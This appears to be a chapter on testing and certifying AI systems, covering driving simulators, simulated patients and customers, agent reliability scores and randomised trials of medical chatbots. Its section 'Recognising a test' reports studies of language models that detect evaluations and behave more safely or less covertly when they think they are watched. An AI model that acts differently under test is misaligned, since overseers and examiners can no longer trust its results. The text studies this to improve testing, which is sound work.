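The Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often a car would crash in normal traffic. Michigan's drivers crash about three times per million miles, so a simulator that imitated normal traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. The researchers instead use importance sampling, in which they make dangerous events more frequent and then correct the estimate to account for the change.

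Suppose another driver runs a red light in 1 of every 10,000 crossings, and the test car hits that driver half the time. If the car never crashes otherwise, its true crash rate is 1 in 20,000 crossings. A simulation of 1,000 normal crossings would most likely contain no crashes.

Now suppose the simulator makes drivers run the light in 1 of every 10 crossings. In 1,000 crossings, about 100 drivers will run it and the car will have about 50 crashes. The raw rate of 5% is far too high, but the examiner knows exactly how much more common the simulator made the dangerous event. Each of these crashes therefore gets a weight equal to the event's normal probability divided by its raised probability:

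(1/10,000) ÷ (1/10) = 0.001

The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is the true rate. A particular simulation might have 43 or 57 crashes, so the estimate will vary, but it will be right on average. To get an equally precise estimate from normal traffic, the examiner would need about a million crossings.

The same reasoning works for any mixture of events. Let *P*(*x*) be the normal probability of event *x*, *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulation, and *c*(*x*) the chance that the car crashes when it happens. The average weighted result is:

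Σ *q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *c*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*x*) *c*(*x*)

The *q*(*x*) cancels, leaving the crash rate in normal traffic, which is what makes the estimate unbiased. This works only if the altered simulation never rules out an event that could cause a crash.

At each moment in the actual test, the program identifies the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash. It multiplies the chance that this vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre by 3,000, up to 1 in 10 at intersections and 1 in 100 elsewhere, while the other vehicles drive normally. To predict which manoeuvres are dangerous, it uses a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. This probably works well when the car has the same weaknesses as a person. If the car has a weakness that people don't, the program may not make the events that expose it more common, so the test could take a very long time to find it.

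Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, which has six signalled intersections and three roundabouts. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles. The true ratio may be smaller, because the simulator counts every contact while the state's crash statistics presumably miss many minor bumps, but this difference can hardly account for a factor of 1,000.

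### What each part missed

The simulated traffic revealed a fault that the 14 scenarios had missed. When another vehicle edged into the system's path while entering a small roundabout, the system tried to plan a new route, encountered an error and stayed where it was. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. The scenario test had 74 cases of a vehicle merging into a roundabout. The system failed most of them in 2025, but by crashing rather than getting stuck. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

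In continuous traffic, the system also stopped halfway through a left turn on a green light. It had predicted that a vehicle on the cross street would run a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on the simulator, argues that continuous simulation is particularly good at producing sequences of unlikely events. A list of separate scenarios contains only the combinations that somebody thought to include.

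The crash rate excludes laps in which the car got stuck, so the roundabout fault doesn't affect the test's main result. But a car that stops in a roundabout is a hazard and may block an ambulance. An examiner should report how often the car gets stuck alongside the crash rate.

In the scenario test, the system couldn't cope with pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. The simulated traffic part of the test was unlikely to reveal this weakness, because Liu and colleagues describe only vehicles in it. Scenarios also make faults easier to diagnose. A developer can't tell from a crash rate of 3.01 per 1,000 miles that the car never steers away from oncoming traffic.

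In both parts, the researchers gave the system the true positions of everything around it, bypassing the software that interprets camera and sensor data. The system hit most of the pedestrians even though it had their exact positions. A real car with the same software would also have to detect them, so it might perform worse. A licence based on these results alone would not cover the ability to detect what is around the car.

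### Real cars on the track

At Mcity, the researchers tested a complete car, a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy vehicle, which turned left across the Tesla's path, and a dummy child, which crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The Tesla could safely drive over the platforms if it failed to stop. It relied on its own cameras. The testers attached only a satellite positioning receiver to time the encounters.

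The Tesla passed all ten cases, five in each scenario. Autoware.Universe had failed both scenarios. At its 2025 failure rates, Autoware would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing ten comparable cases, so the Tesla was very probably better at these two tasks. But ten passes are still far from enough for a licence. Even if the cases were a random sample, a car that failed a quarter of such cases would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten, and the other 12 scenarios remained untested.

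The researchers used augmented reality to test a second car, a Lincoln running Autoware.Universe, because staging continuous traffic with robots would be impractical. It drove on an otherwise empty track while a computer supplied virtual vehicles. In one run, the Lincoln had a green light and braked for a virtual vehicle running the red, but too late to avoid a collision. This setup tests real brakes and steering, but the Lincoln too received the other vehicles' positions directly instead of having to detect them.

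The company May Mobility began putting a shuttle through the two-part test at Mcity before it went into service for older and disabled people in Detroit, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023). Liu and Greg McGuire, who manages Mcity, write in The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test* that the licensing part now has roughly 50 tests and has exposed faults in several commercial systems. They don't name the systems or give their scores, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the test is for the best ones. They also suggest that manufacturers could certify themselves after passing the tests, which would weaken the scheme's main attraction, an independent examiner.

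### How far the simulator can be trusted

Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in the simulator. How closely that estimate matches the crash rate on the road depends on how realistic the simulator is. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as simulated ones, the estimated rate of crashes caused by running red lights will be half the real rate, however many laps the car drives.

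Liu and colleagues tuned their simulator to match Michigan's crash data. Standard models of human driving never crash, so the researchers gave each simulated driver a chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. They compared the resulting crashes with real statistics, adjusted the chances of different errors, and repeated the process until the two agreed. As evidence of realism, they report that the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. This match shows that the tuning worked, but not that the simulator can predict anything it wasn't tuned to reproduce.

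They matched the types and locations of crashes as well as the total, which rules out some unrealistic simulators. But different kinds of human error can produce the same statistics. Suppose drivers in one simulator often look away for one second, and drivers in another occasionally look away for five. Both simulators might produce the right number of rear-end crashes between human drivers. A self-driving car that reacts quickly might avoid most crashes in the first simulator but few in the second.

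The figure of 3.00 is also an average for all of Michigan, and there is no particular reason to expect the same rate in a small town with Mcity's mix of roads. The researchers had no real data to check the simulator's traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights. People may also treat a self-driving car differently from other cars. If it stays eight seconds behind the vehicle in front, for example, impatient drivers will probably keep cutting in.

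These doubts matter little for Autoware.Universe. Even if the simulator exaggerated its crash rate tenfold, the system would still crash about 100 times as often as human drivers, so an examiner could safely refuse it a licence. The doubts matter much more for a good system. If a car's simulated crash rate is half that of human drivers, but the simulator understates the car's real rate by a factor of two, the car is no safer than they are.

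A better check would be to take a robotaxi system with a long record on real roads, run it through the simulator without further tuning, and see whether the predicted crash rate matches the actual one.

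## Simulated patients and simulated workplaces

A simulator can supply the other vehicles in a driving test, but a test of conversation needs someone to play the patient or customer. Medical schools hire actors for this. Developers of AI agents usually use a second language model, which is much cheaper but less like dealing with a person.

### The structured clinical exam

In the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Harden developed in the 1970s, each candidate goes through a series of stations. According to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in German-speaking countries, a candidate spends about 5 to 15 minutes at each one. At one station, a trained actor might complain of chest pain, and the candidate has to take a history, examine him and explain what should happen next. An examiner watches and fills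 in a checklist, an overall rating or both.

A candidate's score usually depends more on the cases than on the examiner. Two examiners who watch the same consultation with the same checklist will tick mostly the same items, but a candidate who handles chest pain well may know little about rashes. Adding stations therefore improves the exam more than adding examiners to each station.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the variance in scores due to candidates' real ability is 1, the variance from case to case is 4, and the variance from examiner to examiner is 1. With *s* stations and *e* examiners in total, the exam's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects ability, is:

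1 / (1 + 4/*s* + 1/*e*)

An exam with ten stations and one examiner at each has a reliability of 0.67. Adding a second examiner to every station raises it only to 0.69, but putting the ten extra examiners at ten new stations raises it to 0.80. *Assessment formats in dental medicine* reports reliabilities from 0.11 to 0.97 for real exams, with typical values of about 0.56 for those with fewer than ten stations and 0.74 for those with more.

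According to the same overview, checklists on their own are the least suitable way of scoring, and overall ratings or a combination of the two are better. Checklists alone are probably even less suitable for AI systems, since a chatbot could tick every box by asking every conceivable question.

The United States no longer has a national exam of this kind. USMLE (2021), the programme that runs the country's medical licensing exams, announced in January 2021 that it would not bring back its Step 2 Clinical Skills exam, which it had suspended early in the pandemic. It had spent months trying to build a better version. In a USMLE podcast, officials mentioned the pandemic, the exam's cost and perceptions of its value, but said no single factor decided it. Candidates had complained about the fee and having to travel to one of six cities. An online version would have had problems with connections,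 supervision and equal access.

Most of these reasons, including air fares and the risk of infection, don't apply to software, but the doubts about the exam's value do. In the Canadian study of a similar exam, only the communication score predicted later complaints.

### AMIE against primary care doctors

The best study of an AI system in this format tested Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model trained for diagnostic conversations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors on 159 invented cases from India, Canada and Britain. For each case, an actor had two text conversations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the doctor then each submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses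 and a plan for what to do next. Three specialists graded each case without knowing whose work they were reading, and the actors gave their own ratings.

AMIE's diagnoses were significantly more accurate than the doctors', whether the specialists counted only the first diagnosis or up to the first ten. AMIE had an advantage when longer lists were compared, because it always gave ten diagnoses and the doctors gave 5.4 on average, but this can't explain its lead on first choices. The specialists also rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The specialists found no significant difference in how often AMIE and the doctors made things up, or in how often they referred patients for more urgent care when they should have.

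AMIE's advantage seems to come from how it interprets patients' answers. When the researchers gave it transcripts of the doctors' conversations, an automatic grader found its diagnoses about as accurate as those from its own conversations, so the doctors had asked equally useful questions. The same grader found no significant difference in accuracy between AMIE's first-choice diagnoses and the doctors', so AMIE's advantage on that measure depends on the specialists' judgement.

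The format also favoured AMIE. It had trained on simulated text consultations, but doctors rarely diagnose patients by live text chat, and those in the study had only two practice sessions. AMIE's replies were much longer too, which may have made it seem more caring.

For certification, the choice of cases is a bigger limitation. Only ten of the 159 cases were designed to have no worrying new diagnosis, whereas much of primary care is ruling out disease. A system that flags disease too readily would do well on the other 149. The study also left out children and psychiatric patients. In a separate test with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were worse when the patient spoke English poorly.

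An examiner also needs to know how often AMIE makes a dangerous mistake, which its average lead over doctors doesn't measure. Even if it had made none in 159 cases, its true rate of dangerous mistakes could be nearly 2%.

Google has since made the consultations more like ordinary practice. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), actors could send skin photographs and heart tracings. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared AMIE with 21 doctors on 100 cases that ran over several visits. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) used 100 cases to compare AMIE by text, AMIE by video and doctors by video. Letting the doctors use video removed their main handicap, which was having to consult by text.

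### AMIE with a doctor in charge

A health service is more likely to let an AI system interview patients if a doctor makes the decisions. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement on 60 cases with a version of AMIE called g-AMIE. It takes the patient's history but must not give individual medical advice, and a second program checks each reply before the patient sees it. g-AMIE then writes up the case and drafts a message to the patient, which an experienced doctor can edit, approve or reject. Two groups of clinicians, one of early-career doctors and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same job under the same rules.

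| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (automatic grading) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing doctor approved the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Experts rated the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE gave forbidden advice in 6 of its 60 consultations, despite the checking program. A conjunctive certificate could refuse it on that ground alone, however good its diagnoses were.

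According to independent evaluators, the reviewing doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 cases and worsened them in 13. Some edits served other purposes, such as telling a patient to seek more urgent care. The evaluators judged the reviewing doctor's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less time than a full text consultation, and the doctors may have needed longer.

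Vedadi and colleagues warn that the study doesn't reproduce any existing clinical practice and probably underestimates the clinicians, who worked under unfamiliar restrictions. But the study still gives an examiner a reason to test the system and its supervisor together. If a certificate requires a doctor's review, somebody should check that the review catches mistakes.

### Simulated customers and written policies

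Similar tests exist for office work. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) puts an agent in charge of customer service for an imaginary shop or airline, with a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The policy allows either the return or the exchange, but not both, and she will choose whichever saves more money.

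Each task has exactly one correct outcome. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's records with the correct ones and checks that the agent gave the customer any information needed. This check is quick and objective, but it misses some policy violations. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could pass even if it issued a refund without asking the customer for the confirmation the policy requires.

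In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Scores on the later versions depend heavily on the job. Artificial Analysis reports a best score of 99.1% on its *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, in which the agent and the customer have to fix a technical problem together, and 51.3% on its *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

The banking tasks are harder partly because the rules are scattered. Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, reports in *τ-knowledge* that the imaginary bank has 698 documents and that a task requires information from 18.6 of them on average. Finding them isn't the only difficulty, because even when Sierra gave the agents the relevant documents in March 2026, the best success rate was only about 40%. A high score with a short policy is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will follow a long one, and an examiner should use the policy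 the agent will work under.

An agent's performance also depends on whether it communicates by text or voice. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that text agents able to reason before replying succeeded on about 85% of tasks, while voice agents succeeded on 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and bad phone lines. Often the voice agent misheard a letter in a name or email address and could not confirm the caller's identity. Voice systems have probably improved since, but a certificate based on text-chat tests shouldn't cover phone calls.

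### Succeeding every time

A system that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, since 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. Yao and colleagues proposed measuring this directly with a score called pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

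Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task, its estimated chance of succeeding four times in a row is 15/70, or 21%. The benchmark averages these estimates over all tasks.

Two systems with the same average success rate can have different pass^8 scores. A system that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o averaged 61% on the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so its chance must have varied considerably from task to task.

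Sierra's results for the banking tasks are similar. GPT-5.5, the leading model in Sierra's own tests, succeeded 37.4% of the time but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in all four attempts.

The most successful model on a single attempt may not be the most consistent. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* has models answer 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents, five times each. Inkling 2 Small has the highest success rate on a single attempt, 71.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest share of questions answered correctly on all five attempts, 62.5%, though it isn't among the top three on a single attempt.

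How much this matters depends on the job. A patient who asks for one renewal has the same chance of a right answer from either of the 90% systems above. But if a patient renews the same prescription every month, the erratic system will probably get it wrong at least once a year, while the predictable one will get it either right or wrong every time.

Repeated success is also only one part of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, add three others, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries:

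- Robustness is how well an agent copes with changes that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded request or a tool that times out.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, so that users know when to check its work.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks constraints and how much harm results.

Researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy had risen. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1%. In effect, a high score on one of the three averaged measures can make up for a low score on another (a compensatory rule), but safety must be met separately (a conjunctive rule).

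### How realistic simulated customers are

In all the *τ*-bench results, a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers instead, in the same 165 shop and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. If the pass mark were 70%, the agent would pass with some simulated customers but fail with real people.

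The simulated customers were too helpful. They gave all the details at the start, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. People were also more likely to get angry and accuse the agent of being ridiculous.

More capable models didn't reliably simulate customers better, and neither did four models trained specifically to imitate users or people. The agent did worse with these four than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the four models' trouble following the role-play instructions. In a small experiment, they told a model to behave more like the people in the study, which improved some of its habits but made it less realistic overall.

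The human customers also disagreed with the automatic scoring. They considered 71% of the conversations scored as failures successful, and 33% of those scored as successes incomplete or unsuccessful. Customers can be wrong, since someone who gets a refund that the policy forbids will still be satisfied. But the disagreement is large enough that an examiner should have experts read some of the conversations.

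In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first showed that, with GPT-4o as the agent, success on the 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model simulated the customer.

They then had people take the place of the simulated customer in 18 of those tasks, chosen so that the agent's success with the simulated customer averaged 50%. With American participants it averaged 45.2%, but the gap was larger for particular tasks. On the hardest, where the agent had failed all five times with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. They conclude that simulation makes hard tasks look harder than they are, but some of this difference is probably a selection effect. An agent that fails five times out of five has sometimes been unlucky, so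 it would do better in new attempts even with the same simulated customer.

More troubling, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. A test with one polite customer who speaks standard English would not reveal these differences.

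Simulated customers can also make a test unfair, for example by not asking for what they were instructed to request. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tests whether they follow their instructions. A fair test requires this, but a simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike any real person.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for large comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. This seems sensible for examiners too. Their figures may not apply to medicine, where each kind of simulated patient would need its own comparison. Actors are probably more realistic than models, but they also work from a script, and a real patient may not know which symptoms matter.

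### Recognising a test

A test with a perfectly realistic simulated customer can still mislead if the agent can tell from something else that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The evidence suggests that many models can tell to some extent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. For every model, the classifier scored a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real-use prompt more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, though the classifier may have picked up differences in style, and a model need not act on the difference.

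Other studies also suggest that models can recognise when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a systematic study by Needham and colleagues (2025) of how models distinguish tests from real use, and a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often identify their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at recognising tests, so the problem will probably grow. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported evaluation awareness in their own models, but they measure it differently, so their figures don't show whose models are most aware.

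Models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour, but not always in the same direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, researchers adjusted how strongly models represented being in a test, and the size and direction of the resulting change in safety-related behaviour differed between models. In another, adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often a model acted covertly. Models that mention being in a test often behave more safely.

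This could distort a certificate. Suppose the prescription system breaks a rule 1% of the time when it classifies a request as a likely test and 10% of the time otherwise. It classifies 80% of test requests and 20% of real ones as likely tests. The examiner will then see a violation rate of 2.8%, but the rate in practice will be 8.2%, so the result can be badly wrong even when the system misclassifies one request in five.

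Evaluation awareness is probably a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of skill. A system that doesn't know the safe dose of a drug won't learn it by recognising that it is being tested, but it might take more care or follow a rule that it would otherwise ignore. Most experiments so far concern safety-related behaviour, so there is little evidence on how much awareness changes ordinary competence.

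Examiners also can't rely on a system to say when it suspects a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a grading model that gives the highest awareness score when a system states that it is in a test and explains how it knows. According to the grading model's instructions, a system that stays silent may still suspect a test, so a low score shows only that the system didn't talk about being in one.

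More realistic tests should help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two sources of a system's suspicion that it is being tested: the task itself and the surroundings, such as a tool's odd replies. To measure both, the institute compared its tests with records of its own staff using a coding agent. Examiners can fix unrealistic surroundings by copying the real ones, but suspicion caused by the task may not need fixing if the test uses the same mix of tasks as real work. A task that looks like a test will then look like one in real work too, and the system should behave the same way in both.

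That argument works for routine renewals, which an examiner can copy from a clinic's records after removing the patients' names, but not for rare and dangerous requests. A test has to include far more of these than a clinic would see, and a run of patients who all want early opioids would look suspicious. The examiner could spread such requests among hundreds of ordinary ones, but each would still be unusual and have an obvious right answer. The examiner also can't easily check the result against the clinic's logs, which may contain only a handful of similar cases.

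## Controlled trials with real users

The tests described so far score what a system does. An examiner may also need to know whether people are better off with the system than without it, which depends on how they use it. Researchers can test this with a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly choose who gets the system and compare the two groups on an outcome, such as recovery from an illness.

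### What random assignment adds

Suppose a health service offers an AI assistant to its 100 doctors. The half who use it make errors in 10% of visits, compared with 16% for the rest. The assistant may have helped, or the more careful doctors may have been more likely to try it. If the service had assigned the assistant by lottery, the two groups would probably have been about equally careful, experienced and busy. A difference in error rates too large to be chance would then have to come from the assistant.

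The measured effect is the average outcome in the group that got the system minus the average in the group that didn't. Researchers normally count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including doctors who got the assistant and ignored it. Leaving those doctors out would bring back the risk of selection bias, since people who ignore an assistant may differ from people who use it. A trial analyzed this way therefore measures the effect of giving people a system, whether or not they use it.

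That effect can be very different from what the system's test score suggests. An excellent system adds nothing if people ignore it or would have found the answer anyway, while a mediocre one can help if it catches mistakes its users often make.

### Medical advice from chatbots

Language models get high exam scores, but a University of Oxford trial found that they didn't help the public assess symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Nature Medicine, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

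Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often but was better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that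 it did so in a little under half of cases.

The transcripts show two places where the models' knowledge got lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone, from the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% |

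The first loss arose because participants often didn't give the models the facts they needed. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also gave conflicting advice in response to similar messages. Two people described almost the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and the models rightly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reprints an exchange in which GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache to someone with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light.

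The second loss came after the model had named a relevant condition, as participants included one in their final answers at most half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. Part of this loss is due to the scoring, because an answer needed only one relevant condition to count as correct and a shorter list is less likely to include one.

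Knowledge tests, which are cheaper than user trials, would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 licensing questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

They also replaced the participants with a language model in 300 simulated conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so the simulation reproduced a bit over half of the drop from the models' own score. But across the ten scenarios, simulated users' success at naming conditions had no relationship to real users' success, so the simulation did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. Simulated users were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users either all chose the right course of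 action or all chose a wrong one.

The trial's participants were not ill and received only £2.25 each, so they may have taken less care than worried patients would. But fear can also make people describe their symptoms badly, so real patients might do better or worse than the participants did. The researchers also replaced 98 participants because a model failed to respond to them, a failure that should count against a service seeking a certificate.

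The three models also date from 2024, so they were two years old by the time many people read about the trial. The University of Oxford (2026) announced the results with the comment that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician", but a trial of these three models can't support such a general conclusion.

### What studies of newer models have measured

Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten simulated cases. Both recognised all five emergencies, while the online symptom checker of Britain's health service underrated the urgency of one. But ten cases are very few, and the study had no real patients, who might leave out a symptom or misunderstand the advice. It updates the first row of the table above but provides no evidence on the other two.

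*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google, addressed the first loss. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The users described their own symptoms, unlike the actors who consulted Google's AMIE. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, either with standard medical questions or with questions the model chose, and their diagnoses were about 28% more accurate on average. Who chose the questions made no significant difference. This suggests that developers can recover some of the lost information by having the chatbot ask for it.

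The chatbot's diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, though the clinicians couldn't ask questions. The accuracy figures come from the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, about 9% of the total. The study had no group without a chatbot, and it scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what people understood or did next. It therefore doesn't show whether interviewing reduces the second loss.

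*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) focuses more on the user's experience. Researchers invited 5,960 American adults to join a study comparing an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask than those who used the chatbot. Participants answered the survey right after the conversation, so the results can't show whether their appointments went better.

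None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison with a current model. Even a repeat would not be enough for Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026). In *Symptom checkers*, they argue that studies based on written cases are not sufficient, and that researchers should recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms at home as they occur.

### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

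Medical training doesn't guarantee that people will use a model well. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, from 2025, it improved their decisions about treatment, but they took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI improved their diagnoses, but doctors with AI were not reliably better than the AI alone. Doctors may also accept a model's mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) bases the finding in its title on 736 decisions by 46 doctors who didn't know that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong.

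Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, built an assistant that requires less of its users. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The assistant, AI Consult, sends their notes to GPT-4o in the background at each stage of a visit. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red warning stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician still makes every decision.

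*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics after Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. The rates here were calculated from the relative and absolute reductions in the study.

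| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | About 28% | About 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | About 35% | About 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | About 35% | About 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | About 57% | About 49% | 13% |

These are large improvements, but the graders saw only the notes. Clinicians with the assistant wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care. Two doctors who graded the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the graders and took part in the analysis.

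The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the assistant. In the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by a statistically insignificant 4%. Penda then coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as advisers and showed each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved compared with others. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved warning fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 13%. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also made the assistant faster and adjusted its instructions during the first month, but the underlying model stayed the same throughout.

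Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to quality, because those who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so.

A second trial in Penda's clinics used patients' health as the main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Nature Medicine, 2026) enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

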